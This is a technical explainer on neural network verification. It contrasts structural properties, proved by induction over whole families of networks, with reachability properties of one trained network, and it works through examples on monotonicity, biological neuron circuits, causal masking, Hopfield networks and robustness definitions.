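# Structural and reachability properties in neural network verification

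## Networks, specifications and the two kinds of claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that such a function behaves in a stated way. Their methods come from program verification, which dates back to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a small factorial routine correct. Turing could check the routine against the definition of the factorial. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that nobody can do the same for a network that recognises cats or translates English into Hindi, because no mathematical definition of the task exists. Researchers instead write down narrower properties that a good network should have, and try to prove those.

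The properties take one of two logical forms. Some apply to every network with a certain feature, whatever its size, while others apply to one trained network and a stated set of inputs. People call a network "verified" based on either form, although the two support different conclusions.

### What a network computes

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed function a, the activation function, to every entry of the result:

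L(x) = a(W·x + b)

The entries of W are the weights and the entries of b are the biases. Training sets both, and the word "weights" covers both here unless the biases need separate mention. A network with l layers is the composition

F(x) = L_l( … L_2(L_1(x)) … )

Each entry of a layer's output is the value of one neuron. Layers before the last are hidden layers, and a layer is fully connected if each of its neurons receives every output of the previous layer. Much verification work deals with the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network's architecture consists of its layers and their sizes, connections and activation functions, but not the numbers learned in training.

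Two very small networks will serve as a running example. Both take two inputs, x1 and x2, and have one hidden layer with two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(3·x1 + x2 − 2)

Networks A and B take an input (x1, x2) and have the same two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(3x1 + x2 − 2). Network A outputs h1 + h2 and network B outputs h1 − h2, so they share an architecture and differ only in the output weight on h2, which is 1 in A and −1 in B. At the input (1, 1), h1 = ReLU(1 + 2 − 1) = 2 and h2 = ReLU(3 + 1 − 2) = 2, so A returns 4 and B returns 0.

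### Tests, specifications and counterexamples

That evaluation at (1, 1) was a test. Engineers have traditionally validated networks by testing them on a large collection of inputs, but Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so no collection of tests can cover them all. A proof covers a whole set of inputs at once, but it requires an exact statement of what to prove, called a specification.

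A specification consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs in question, and a postcondition, which describes the outputs they must lead to. If X is the set of inputs that meet the precondition and Y is the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is that x ∈ X implies F(x) ∈ Y. For network A, X might be the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and Y the numbers up to 4. Albarghouthi gives an example from a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. The specification requires the score for doing nothing to be below 1,500 if the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away.

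A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but leads to an output that violates the postcondition. For example, the single point (1, 1) refutes the assertion that network A's output stays strictly below 4 on the whole square. No number of passed tests could have proved that assertion.

Verification tools take queries in a form based on this fact. The field's common language for writing them is VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query precisely as the question of whether, for given networks, some input makes every assertion in the query true. The user writes assertions that describe a violation of the property. To check whether network A's output ever exceeds 4 on the square, the user asserts that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and that the output is greater than 4. If no input satisfies all of these assertions, the property holds.

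The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, follows the same convention, and its rules treat the two possible answers differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and an undecided one scores zero. The organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, since the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it. Rounding errors complicate this check. Earlier competitions let a counterexample miss the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfied it only to within 0.0001, the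 tool kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that had reported the opposite.

### Verifiers, provers and induction

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts as input. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that contains all the outputs the network can produce from X, and usually some others. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no real outputs.

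Definitions of completeness vary a little. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), an algorithm is complete if it reports every true property as true. Liu and colleagues also require its reports of violations to be correct. Albarghouthi applies "sound" and "complete" to the logical formula that represents a network, rather than to the algorithm. The formula is sound if it captures all of the network's behaviour, and complete if it allows only behaviour the network has.

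Soundness also depends on the mathematical model of the network. The definitions above treat F as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Roy and colleagues observe that many verifiers reason about the real-valued function and are therefore not sound for the deployed network. Their standard requires the user to authorise real-valued reasoning explicitly, by declaring the network's inputs and outputs to be of type "real".

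A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data has a solution. To check a network with one, each neuron is translated into part of a formula. The first neuron of the running example becomes two conditions: if x1 + 2·x2 − 1 is positive, h1 equals it, and otherwise h1 equals 0. The full formula combines these with the conditions for h2 and the output and a description of a violation. A solution is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that no solution exists, it has proved the property. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an SMT solver specifically for ReLU networks, and that work led to specialised neural network verifiers such as Marabou. These tools run without human help once they are given a network and a property.

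With an interactive theorem prover, by contrast, a person states a theorem and constructs the proof, often with a good deal of automation, and the program checks it. Examples are Lean, Isabelle, Agda, Imandra and Rocq (formerly Coq). *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for defining and verifying networks in Lean, describes Lean as a programming language and a prover with a small trusted kernel. The kernel checks finished proofs, so a mistake elsewhere in the system should not let a false theorem through. These provers also support proof by induction, which a solver for formulas about one fixed network does not need.

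Induction proves a claim for infinitely many cases by showing that it holds in the smallest case and that, whenever it holds in one case, it holds in the next. For networks, the cases can be numbers of layers. For example, induction can prove that any network with ReLU activations and zero biases maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output. A network with no layers returns its input unchanged, so the claim holds for zero layers. If the claim holds for every such network with k layers, then a layer added to one of them receives only zeros and computes ReLU(W·0 + 0), which is zero for any weight matrix W. The claim therefore holds for k + 1 layers, and hence for every depth. The proof does not depend on the widths of the layers or the values of the weights.

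### The two forms

The names for the two kinds of claim come from Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues (2022), in *CheckINN*, a library for reasoning about networks in Imandra. A structural property has the form "any neural network F that satisfies a property Q1, also satisfies a property Q2". A reachability property has the form: for the given network F, if R1 holds of the input, then R2 holds of the output. With the quantifiers written out, and with F₀ for the given network, these are

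structural: for all F, Q1(F) implies Q2(F)
reachability: for all x, R1(x) implies R2(F₀(x))

Desmartin and colleagues call some properties "structural" because the proofs rely on the structure that Q1 captures, usually by induction. They call others "reachability" properties because the proofs follow how the input property R1 propagates through the network.

In the structural form, the network varies. It may have any number of layers, of any width and with any weights, as long as it satisfies Q1. For example, the claim about zero biases has "every activation is ReLU and every bias is zero" as Q1 and "F(0) = 0" as Q2. It does not apply to networks A and B, whose biases include −1 and −2. Desmartin and colleagues' first example is that a fully connected network with positive weights is monotone, meaning that its outputs never fall when its inputs rise. In that example, Q2 contains a quantifier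 over pairs of inputs, nested inside the quantifier over networks.

In a reachability claim, the network and all its weights are fixed, and only the input varies. For example, one such claim is that network A returns at most 4 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The best-known case is ε-ball robustness, the property that a network treats all inputs within a distance ε of a given input alike. A reachability claim that is true of one network need not hold for a similar one. Networks A and B differ in only one weight, but the claim with the single point (1, 1) as precondition and "the output is at least 1" as postcondition is true of A and false of B.

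The two forms also require different counterexamples. An input is enough to refute a reachability property, while refuting a structural property takes a network that satisfies Q1 but not Q2, along with particular inputs if Q2 concerns inputs.

Desmartin and colleagues describe structural properties as showing how a feature of a network's architecture influences its behaviour, but whether the weights are positive depends on their trained values. Networks A and B have the same architecture, yet only A has all positive weights (biases excluded). Q1 can therefore be a condition that training may or may not produce, in which case someone has to check it on the trained network before applying the theorem.

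A property's subject matter also does not determine its form. Albarghouthi writes monotonicity as a specification for one given network f, requiring that f(x) be at least f(x') for any two inputs where x is greater than x'. This is a question about one function, and it becomes structural only when a quantifier over networks is added in front. A reachability property can even be written in structural form by letting Q1 be "F is network A", but the quantifier then ranges over a single network, so there is no family of networks to do induction over.

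Most verification tools deal only with the second form. In VNN-COMP an instance consists of a specification, a network and a time limit, so the network is part of every question. A VNN-LIB query likewise has a truth value only once the user supplies the network files.

In a companion paper, *Neural Networks in Imandra*, Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya (2022) drew the same contrast without yet using the two names, and credited the first, structural kind of property to work by Elisabetta De Maria and others on biological neurons. That work concerns neuronal archetypes, small circuits of a few nerve cells from which larger circuits are built. One archetype is a chain in which each neuron feeds the next, and another is a pair of neurons that inhibit each other. In *On the use of formal methods to model and verify neuronal archetypes*, De Maria, Bahrami and colleagues compared two ways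 of proving how such circuits behave: model checkers, which automatically verify how a system evolves, and proofs in Coq.

The neurons in this work differ from those of a feed-forward network. In *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues, 2025), a neuron emits 1 at each moment if its potential p(t) has reached a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The potential is the weighted sum of the current inputs plus r·p(t − 1), a decayed remainder of the previous potential. The second term drops out if the neuron has just fired. The model includes time, and some of the circuits contain loops. The generality of the theorems carried over to artificial networks. Bahrami and colleagues point out that model checkers had proved properties of the archetypes for given parameter intervals, and could not handle inputs of arbitrary length. Their Rocq proofs can cover any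 input sequence, any length of time or any number of neurons. Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya noted that, since Q1 usually puts no limit on network size, such a theorem avoids the problem of scaling verification to ever larger networks.

### Other uses of the same words

The words "reachability", "induction" and "structural" also have older meanings in related work. For example, Albarghouthi's definition of a network as a graph lists, under "structural properties", the condition that every node be reachable from some input node. There, "structural" and "reachable" describe how a single graph is wired and don't have their 2022 senses.

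In control engineering, reachability concerns how a system's state changes over time. A network that steers a vehicle changes the vehicle's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines reachability analysis as determining which states such a closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states after one or more time steps. A reachability property in the sense of Desmartin and colleagues concerns a single pass through the network, without time steps or an environment. Liu and colleagues use the word in a third way, for the family of algorithms that compute sets of possible values layer by layer, as distinct from the families based on optimisation and on search. All three families work on the same kind of claim, so a search algorithm may well settle a reachability property without computing any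 set of reachable outputs.

Induction can also run over time steps instead of layers. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) illustrates this with a counter s that starts at 0, goes up by one at each step and returns to 0 after 3. The statement 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is an inductive invariant because it is true at the start and, if it is true now, it is true after the next step. So s never leaves that range. In a second version of the example, a neural network decides at each step whether the counter resets. The induction is still over time steps, and the network is the same fixed function at each one. Zhou and Tripakis split the inductive step into two parts and give the part about the network to a neural network verifier, so the induction over time includes a reachability property in the 2022 sense.

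"Structural" is also used in software testing, where structural coverage measures how much of a program's code a set of tests has exercised. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage, which measures which statements have run. A set of tests achieves neuron coverage if each hidden neuron is active on at least one test. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also evaluates stricter criteria, adapted from a NASA standard for high-integrity software, that require the tests to show each neuron in one layer independently affecting neurons in the next. All of these criteria grade a set of tests on one network, and even a perfect grade places no limit on how the network behaves on untested inputs. In the running example, the single test (1, 1) gives both hidden neurons the value 2, so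 it achieves full neuron coverage of both network A and network B.

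## Structural properties and proof by induction

Proof by induction on the size of a network works only if the smaller network used in the induction step also satisfies the condition Q1. This step splits a network into a smaller network and one extra layer or neuron, then applies the claim to the smaller network. If Q1 is "every weight is at least zero", the smaller network still satisfies it, because removing a layer leaves the other weights unchanged. Induction doesn't work for the condition "labels 99% of cat photographs correctly", because a network without its last layer no longer produces labels.

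This limits the choice of theorems considerably. Desmartin and colleagues concede that structural properties are hard to find unless the networks are small.

### Monotone networks

For two input vectors x and x', write x ≤ x' if no entry of x exceeds the corresponding entry of x'. A network F is monotone if x ≤ x' always implies F(x) ≤ F(x'). A bank might want this of a network that scores loan applicants, so that a higher income never lowers the score. The structural theorem is:

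If a fully connected network has no negative weights (biases excluded) and all its activation functions are non-decreasing, then it is monotone.

The proof is by induction on the number of layers. A network with no layers returns its input, so it is monotone. Now suppose the theorem holds for networks with k layers, and take a network with k + 1 layers that meets the conditions. Its first k layers form a network G that also meets them, so x ≤ x' gives G(x) ≤ G(x'). Call these two vectors u and u'. A neuron in the last layer has weights w1, …, wn and a bias b. Its weighted sums for the two inputs differ by

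(w1·u'1 + … + wn·u'n + b) − (w1·u1 + … + wn·un + b) = w1·(u'1 − u1) + … + wn·(u'n − un)

No weight is negative and u ≤ u', so every product on the right is at least zero. The weighted sum therefore does not decrease, and neither does the neuron's output, because the activation function is non-decreasing. The same holds for every neuron in the layer, which completes the inductive step.

The bias cancels, so it can have any sign. Network A from the running example is therefore monotone despite its biases of −1 and −2. Network B has an output weight of −1, so the theorem does not apply to it. B is not monotone, since raising x1 from 0 to 1 while x2 stays at 1 lowers its output from 1 to 0. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the function −ReLU(−x) uses two weights of −1 but never falls as x rises, because it returns x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Imposing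 the condition during training can reduce accuracy.

Desmartin and colleagues proved a version of this theorem in Imandra. They represent a network as a list ws of weight matrices and a list bs of bias vectors, with one entry per layer, and write i and i' for two inputs. Because the lists can have any length, the theorem covers networks of any depth and width. It assumes that the weights, the biases and the input i are positive (positive_3d ws, positive_2d bs, positive i) and that every entry of i' is greater than or equal to the corresponding entry of i (gte i' i). The conclusion is gte (network ws bs i') (network ws bs i), which means that every output for i' is greater than or equal to the corresponding output for i.

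They first asked Imandra to find the proof automatically. Imandra begins by simplifying a goal and searching for small counterexamples. It then rewrites and generalises whatever remains, and if the goal is still open, it constructs an induction and starts again. For the monotonicity theorem it found six possible inductions, merged them into two and selected one by a scoring rule. The selected induction runs over ws and bs together and removes one layer at a time. The proof then stalled. After examining the subgoals that Imandra could not simplify, Desmartin and colleagues added two lemmas:

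positivity lemma: a layer with positive weights and biases turns a positive input into a positive output
layer lemma: if such a layer receives a positive input i and an input i' that is at least as large, its output for i' is at least its output for i

Imandra proved both lemmas without further help and then completed the theorem. Desmartin and colleagues report that similar proofs in Coq needed more guidance from the user.

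The theorem needs the positivity lemma because Imandra's induction removes the first layer of the network, whereas the proof above removes the last. The remaining network takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs. Before Imandra can apply the theorem to that network, it must show that these inputs satisfy all the hypotheses, including that they are positive.

The proof above never uses the sign of an input or a bias, so it needs neither that hypothesis nor the one on biases. Without them, the positivity lemma is unnecessary, and a layer lemma that omits both hypotheses is enough for the induction.

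The extra hypotheses also exclude the cases in which the activation function matters most. If the weights, biases and inputs are all positive, every weighted sum is positive, and ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network therefore only multiplies and adds on the inputs that the Imandra theorem covers. Network A is monotone, but the theorem does not cover it because it has negative biases.

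### Neuronal archetypes

The theorems about small circuits of biological neurons also rest on induction, but they involve time as well as size. The neurons of Bahrami and colleagues, introduced above, follow the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model. With inputs x1(t), …, xm(t) that are each 0 or 1, a potential p(t) and an output y(t), its equations are:

p(t) = w1·x1(t) + … + wm·xm(t), if p(t − 1) ≥ τ
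p(t) = w1·x1(t) + … + wm·xm(t) + r·p(t − 1), otherwise
y(t) = 1 if p(t) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The potential starts at p(0) = 0. The threshold τ is positive, the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the leak factor r lies between 0 and 1. A neuron fires when its output is 1.

For example, take a neuron with one input, a weight of 0.6, a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.5. If the input is always 1, the potential rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then to 1.05, when the neuron fires. The next potential is 0.6 again, so the neuron fires every third step.

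One of the Rocq theorems concerns inhibition. If a neuron starts in its initial state and has no positive weights, it never fires, whatever the number of inputs or the input sequence. The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. Before any input arrives, the output is 0. At each later step, the weighted sum of the inputs is at most zero. If the previous potential had reached the threshold τ, the new potential would be just this sum, which is below τ because τ is positive. Otherwise, the new potential is at most r·p(t − 1), which is below τ because p(t − 1) is below τ and r is at most 1.

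Another theorem states that a neuron with a single input, whose weight w is at least the threshold, outputs a 0 followed by an exact copy of its input. The neuron's potential starts at 0, and whenever it reaches w it triggers a reset, so no potential carries over to the next step. An input of 1 therefore brings the potential to w, and an input of 0 brings it to 0, so the neuron fires exactly when it receives a 1. Bahrami and colleagues call this the delayer effect.

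If the weight is below the threshold, as in the example with 0.6, the neuron cannot fire at two successive steps. After it fires, only the current input counts, and one input is too weak to reach the threshold.

A theorem extends the delayer effect to chains of any length, in which each neuron feeds the next. If every connection, including the one from outside, has a weight at least as large as the receiving neuron's threshold, then the nth neuron delays the input by n steps. The induction is now over the neurons. The first neuron delays the input by one step. If the nth neuron delays it by n steps, the next neuron adds one more step by the delayer effect. For example, when the input is 111010110, the third neuron outputs 0001110101, with the last two input symbols still to come. The condition on the weights suits this induction because it still holds when the last neuron is removed.

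Circuits with loops need more delicate conditions. In a negative loop, one neuron activates a second, which inhibits the first. Bahrami and colleagues prove that the activating neuron repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0 for as long as it receives a constant input of 1. The theorem requires each excitatory weight to be at least the threshold of the neuron it feeds, and the inhibitory weight to exactly cancel the weight of the external input. This cancellation keeps the activating neuron's potential from becoming negative, which would delay its next firing and could break the pattern. A second version of the theorem replaces the cancellation with more complicated inequalities.

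De Maria and colleagues had earlier examined similar circuits with a model checker named Kind2. They wrote the neurons as programs in Lustre, a language for systems that react to inputs at every time step. For example, their sample neuron has a threshold of 105 and five fixed coefficients for recent inputs, and their sample chain has exactly three neurons. Kind2 needed at most 0.25 seconds for an archetype. For two neurons that inhibit each other, they plotted pairs of inhibiting weights and marked those for which one neuron silenced the other within four time steps. These results hold for the plotted pairs but do not prove anything about the values between them.

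De Maria and colleagues write that their checks "deal with infinite values" but "cannot cover the whole parameter space". This does not quite match the later complaint by Bahrami and colleagues about inputs of arbitrary length. Kind2 uses a form of induction over time steps, so the clearer advantage of the Rocq proofs is that they cover all weights that meet a condition and chains of any length. De Maria and colleagues estimate that each of their own Coq proofs took one person about two full-time weeks on average, and that the proof of the delayer effect took about a month.

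### A network that recognises smiles

Users usually want a classifier to label things correctly, and monotonicity and delays are not closely related to that. Desmartin and colleagues looked for a structural theorem about correct labelling. They used a data set of 144 drawings of faces, each 9 by 9 pixels, and a network that classifies them as happy or sad.

It is a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Its first layer slides small matrices of trained numbers, known as filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the entries of a filter by the pixels underneath and adds the results. For a 2-by-2 filter K and an image J, the value at row i and column n is

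M(i, n) = K(1,1)·J(i, n) + K(1,2)·J(i, n+1) + K(2,1)·J(i+1, n) + K(2,2)·J(i+1, n+1)

This value tends to be high where the image resembles the filter. A pooling layer then divides the grid into blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. These values form a vector a. A fully connected layer uses a to compute one score for "happy" and another for "sad", and the network outputs the label with the higher score.

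The intended theorem is that if the filters are adequate and the last layer is well tuned, the network labels as happy every image that meets a human specification of a happy face. The specification defines a happy face as one with a smile, which consists of a left and a right diagonal on either side of the mouth region, joined by a horizontal line. This definition is idealised, so the theorem would guarantee correct labels only for textbook cases, and not for distorted drawings or faces seen from an odd angle, which are the usual reason for training a network.

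Filter adequacy was harder to define than the smile. A person designing filters for this task might draw diagonal lines. Desmartin and colleagues trained a network to 100% accuracy on the data set, but its filters looked different and had no obvious interpretation. However, both the hand-made and the learnt filters produced a clear pattern after pooling, with two small diagonals in the bottom corners. They therefore call a filter adequate if a smiling face produces this pattern in the pooling layer. For a particular trained filter, adequacy is a reachability property of the first layers.

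What remains is to say when the last layer is well tuned. Let w^x be the weights for "happy" and w^y the weights for "sad". Leaving out the biases and the activation function, the network chooses "happy" if

a1·w^x1 + … + an·w^xn > a1·w^y1 + … + an·w^yn

"Happy" would get the higher score if every weight in w^x exceeded its counterpart in w^y and the entries of a were non-negative and not all zero. Real networks do not meet the condition on the weights, because each class has higher weights for its own features. Desmartin and colleagues therefore compare the weights only where the entries of a are large. They call an entry extreme if it lies above a* + (a_max − a*)/2, the midpoint between the mean a* and the largest entry a_max. The vector has a distinct pattern if every entry is either extreme or below the mean. Their Extreme Values Lemma states that if a has a distinct pattern and w^x exceeds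 w^y at every extreme entry, then "happy" gets the higher score.

As they point out, the lemma is false without further restrictions. Take a = (10, 1, 1, 1). Its mean is 3.25 and the midpoint is 6.625, so 10 is extreme and the other entries are below the mean. Let the "happy" weights be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the "sad" weights be (0.9, 1, 1, 1). The "happy" weight is larger at the extreme entry, so the lemma's conditions hold. But "happy" scores 10 and "sad" scores 9 + 3 = 12. The counterexample works because the lemma allows the advantage at the extreme entries to be very small and does not limit the weights elsewhere.

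Desmartin and colleagues give two restricted cases in which the conclusion follows. In one, every entry of a is 0 or 1, and both values occur. The mean then lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the ones are extreme and the zeros are below the mean. Each score is the sum of the weights at the ones, and "happy" has the larger weight at each of them.

Imandra proved this case for vectors of any length and found the induction over the vector's entries automatically. The formulation made the proof easier by labelling every entry "extreme" or "normal" and assuming that extreme entries equal 1 and normal entries equal 0. The short argument about the mean, which connects these labels to the original definition, exists only on paper.

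The other case requires the entries of a to be positive and all the weights to be 0 or 1. It also requires enough extreme entries. Let m be their number. At each of them w^x exceeds w^y, so w^x must be 1 and w^y must be 0. The "happy" score is therefore more than

m·(a* + (a_max − a*)/2) = m·(a* + a_max)/2

The "sad" score gets nothing from the extreme entries. Each of the other n − m entries is below a* and contributes at most its own value, so the "sad" score is at most (n − m)·a*. "Happy" is sure to win if

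m·(a* + a_max)/2 ≥ (n − m)·a*

Dividing by a* and collecting the terms in m gives m·(1.5 + a_max/(2a*)) ≥ n, or

m ≥ n / (1.5 + a_max/(2a*))

Some bound of this kind is necessary. If a consists of one 10 and nine 3s, its mean is 3.7 and only the 10 is extreme. When "happy" has weight 1 at the 10 and "sad" has weight 1 at every other entry, "happy" loses by 10 to 27. The bound excludes this example because it requires at least 3.5 extreme entries. It also excludes some harmless vectors, such as (10, 1, 1, 1). This vector has one extreme entry and the bound requires about 1.3, yet with weights of 0 and 1 "happy" would always win by at least 10 to 3.

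Imandra could not prove this second case for vectors of arbitrary length. Desmartin and colleagues therefore fixed the length, which let Imandra expand all the recursive definitions and reduce the claim to a formula that an SMT solver could decide. The largest dimension they could verify within 300 seconds was 8. The result covers infinitely many weight and input vectors of that size, but the general bound depends on the proof by hand.

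The two cases suggest that one could build a network the theorem would cover by converting the pooled values to 0 or 1 with a threshold, or by using a training method that produces weights of 0 and 1. Desmartin and colleagues describe assembling the full theorem from such parts as trivial, but someone would still have to show that the learnt filters are adequate for every smile in the specification.

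The example also shows why correct labelling is hard to prove by induction on layers. Adequacy describes the joint effect of the first layers and good tuning describes the last layer, so after removing a layer, the network no longer satisfies the condition in any useful sense. The proof uses induction only over the entries of one vector.

### Causal masking in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a structural property that suits induction on layers much better. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, and every layer then computes a new vector for each position. Each layer's attention step computes a weighted average of information from several positions, and a causal mask restricts the average for each position to that position and earlier ones.

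Let x_t be the vector at position t when it enters a layer. The layer has trained matrices Q, K and V, and d is the length of the vectors Q·x_t. Attention computes

score(t, s) = (Q·x_t)·(K·x_s) / √d
α(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / [exp(score(t, 1)) + … + exp(score(t, t))], for s ≤ t
z_t = α(t, 1)·V·x_1 + … + α(t, t)·V·x_t

The rest of the layer combines x_t and z_t into the new vector for position t, without using any other position. Real transformers compute several such averages in parallel, but this doesn't affect the argument. The theorem is that, for any weights, two texts with the same first t tokens produce the same output at position t.

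The induction needs the slightly stronger claim that, after every layer, the vectors at all positions from 1 to t are the same for both texts. Knowing this only for position t would not be enough, because the next layer's attention at t also uses the vectors at earlier positions.

Before the first layer, each vector depends only on the token at its position and the position itself, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after k layers. For any position s up to t, layer k + 1 computes the new vector from the vectors at positions 1 to s. Those vectors and the layer's weights are the same for both texts, so the new vector is too. The claim therefore holds after k + 1 layers. If the output at t depends only on the final layer's vector at t, the theorem follows.

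A causal transformer computes exactly the same vectors for "the cat" in "the cat sat" and "the cat ran". Software that generates text can therefore store its results for earlier tokens and reuse them when it adds a new one.

Training cannot break this property, because the weights do not appear in Q1. The monotonicity theorem, by contrast, does not apply to a network with even one negative weight. Q1 must still hold in every layer, however. One layer without a mask can carry information from a later token to an earlier position, and masked layers after it will pass that information on. An operation that normalises values across the whole text, or ranks all its tokens to decide which ones to process, can have the same effect.

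Whether the theorem applies also depends on how the software implements the mask. Many programs compute all the scores and add a very large negative number to those for later positions. In exact arithmetic this gives later tokens a tiny but nonzero weight, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In floating-point arithmetic the weight is usually so small that it rounds to exactly zero, so rounding helps the proof here, although it causes problems in most verification work.

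### Hopfield networks

Some recurrent networks have no layers to remove, because their signals can travel in cycles. For these networks, a natural property to prove is that the network eventually stops changing. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) proves this in Lean for every network in one class of recurrent networks.

A Hopfield network has n neurons, each in state 1 or −1. The weight w_uv between neurons u and v is the same in both directions, and no neuron is connected to itself. When neuron u updates, it adds up the other neurons' states, each multiplied by the weight between that neuron and u. It takes the value 1 if this sum, net_u, is at least its threshold θ_u, and −1 otherwise. A state is stable if no update would change it. If neurons update one at a time, the network provably reaches a stable state after finitely many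 updates. If they take turns in a fixed order, n·2^n updates are enough.

The proof assigns an energy to each state, where s_u is the state of neuron u:

E = −½·(sum of w_uv·s_u·s_v over all ordered pairs u ≠ v) + (sum of θ_u·s_u over all u)

When only neuron u updates, the terms that do not contain s_u cancel, and the change in energy is

ΔE = (old s_u − new s_u)·(net_u − θ_u)

If u switches from 1 to −1, then net_u is below θ_u, so the energy falls. If u switches from −1 to 1, then net_u is at least θ_u, so the energy falls or stays the same. Whenever the energy stays the same, the number of neurons in state 1 rises. The network can therefore never return to a state it has left. Since there are only 2^n states, the network changes state fewer than 2^n times. When the neurons are updated in turn, every round of n updates either changes the state or shows that it is stable, which gives the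 bound.

This argument uses a quantity that cannot decrease forever instead of induction on layers, but it also needs its condition, symmetric weights, to hold after each step. An update changes only the neurons' states, so the weights stay symmetric.

The restriction to one update at a time is essential. Suppose two neurons with a weight of 1 between them and thresholds of 0 start in the state (1, −1). If both update at once, each takes the other's value, and the network alternates between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) forever. If only the first updates, the network moves to (−1, −1) and stays there.

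Some training rules guarantee symmetric weights. The Hebbian rule, which stores patterns in a Hopfield network, computes the weight from u to v by multiplying the entries for u and v in each pattern and summing the products over all patterns, so the weight from v to u is the same. Cipollina and colleagues formalised this rule too, and showed that the patterns are stable states when they are mutually orthogonal and there are fewer of them than neurons. They extended the work to Boltzmann machines, in which neurons update at random, and proved that the probabilities of the possible states converge to a unique distribution.

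Writing the convergence proof in Lean exposed a condition that textbooks often omit. The order of updates must be fair, meaning that at any point in the sequence every neuron still has an update to come. Otherwise a neuron whose state would change might never be updated, and the network could remain in an unstable state indefinitely. Cipollina and colleagues proved in a separate lemma that updating the neurons in a fixed cycle is fair.

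## Reachability properties and how verifiers settle them

A proof of a reachability claim can use the network's actual weights, and the claim does not have to remain true if a layer is removed. Users can therefore ask about almost any property they can express in terms of inputs and outputs. Most ask about robustness, because a barely noticeable change to an image can make an accurate network switch labels.

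### Four versions of ε-ball robustness

Let x̂ be an input whose correct class is y, such as a photograph of a shirt. The ε-ball around x̂ contains every input x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε. Most benchmarks measure this distance by the largest change in any single entry, so the ball is really a box in which each pixel value can move by up to ε. Write f(x) for the network's scores, one per class, f(x)_y for the score of class y, and ‖·‖ for a distance between outputs. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, distinguish four properties, each of which has to hold for every x in the ball:

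classification robustness: class y has the highest score in f(x)
standard robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|
strong (or approximate) classification robustness: f(x)_y > η

They link each version to a training method that implicitly optimizes for it. The strong version, for example, is linked to training with logical constraints. Such training needs useful gradients, which a threshold on a single score provides but the condition "class y has the highest score" does not.

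Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = ε·L, because the input moves by at most ε. In Network B from the running example, both hidden neurons are active within 0.5 of the point (1, 1), so the output there is 1 − 2·x1 + x2. If neither input moves by more than d, the output moves by at most 3d. The network therefore satisfies Lipschitz robustness there with L = 3, and standard robustness with δ = 1.5.

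Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. The output of the one-input network ReLU(10x) − ReLU(10x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.1, then stays at 1. Around x̂ = 0 the output never changes by more than 1, so the network satisfies standard robustness with δ = 1 for any ε, but it violates Lipschitz robustness for every L below 10. Casadio and colleagues note that some models with standard robustness do not satisfy Lipschitz robustness for any L. This is true of functions in general, but every ReLU network satisfies Lipschitz robustness for a large enough L, so for these networks the question is which L to require.

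If the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, since no other class can then match y. The implication fails at η = 0.4, because y could have probability 0.45 and another class 0.55. The converse fails at η = 0.52, the value used in earlier work, because a network could give y a probability of 0.4 and two other classes 0.3 each, which yields the right label but falls below η.

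Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues describe an ambiguous handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. A small change to the image could raise this to 91%, which moves the output a long way but keeps the label, or lower it to 49%, which barely moves the output but flips the label to 9. A network that returns the same scores for every input has perfect standard and Lipschitz robustness, although it is useless as a classifier.

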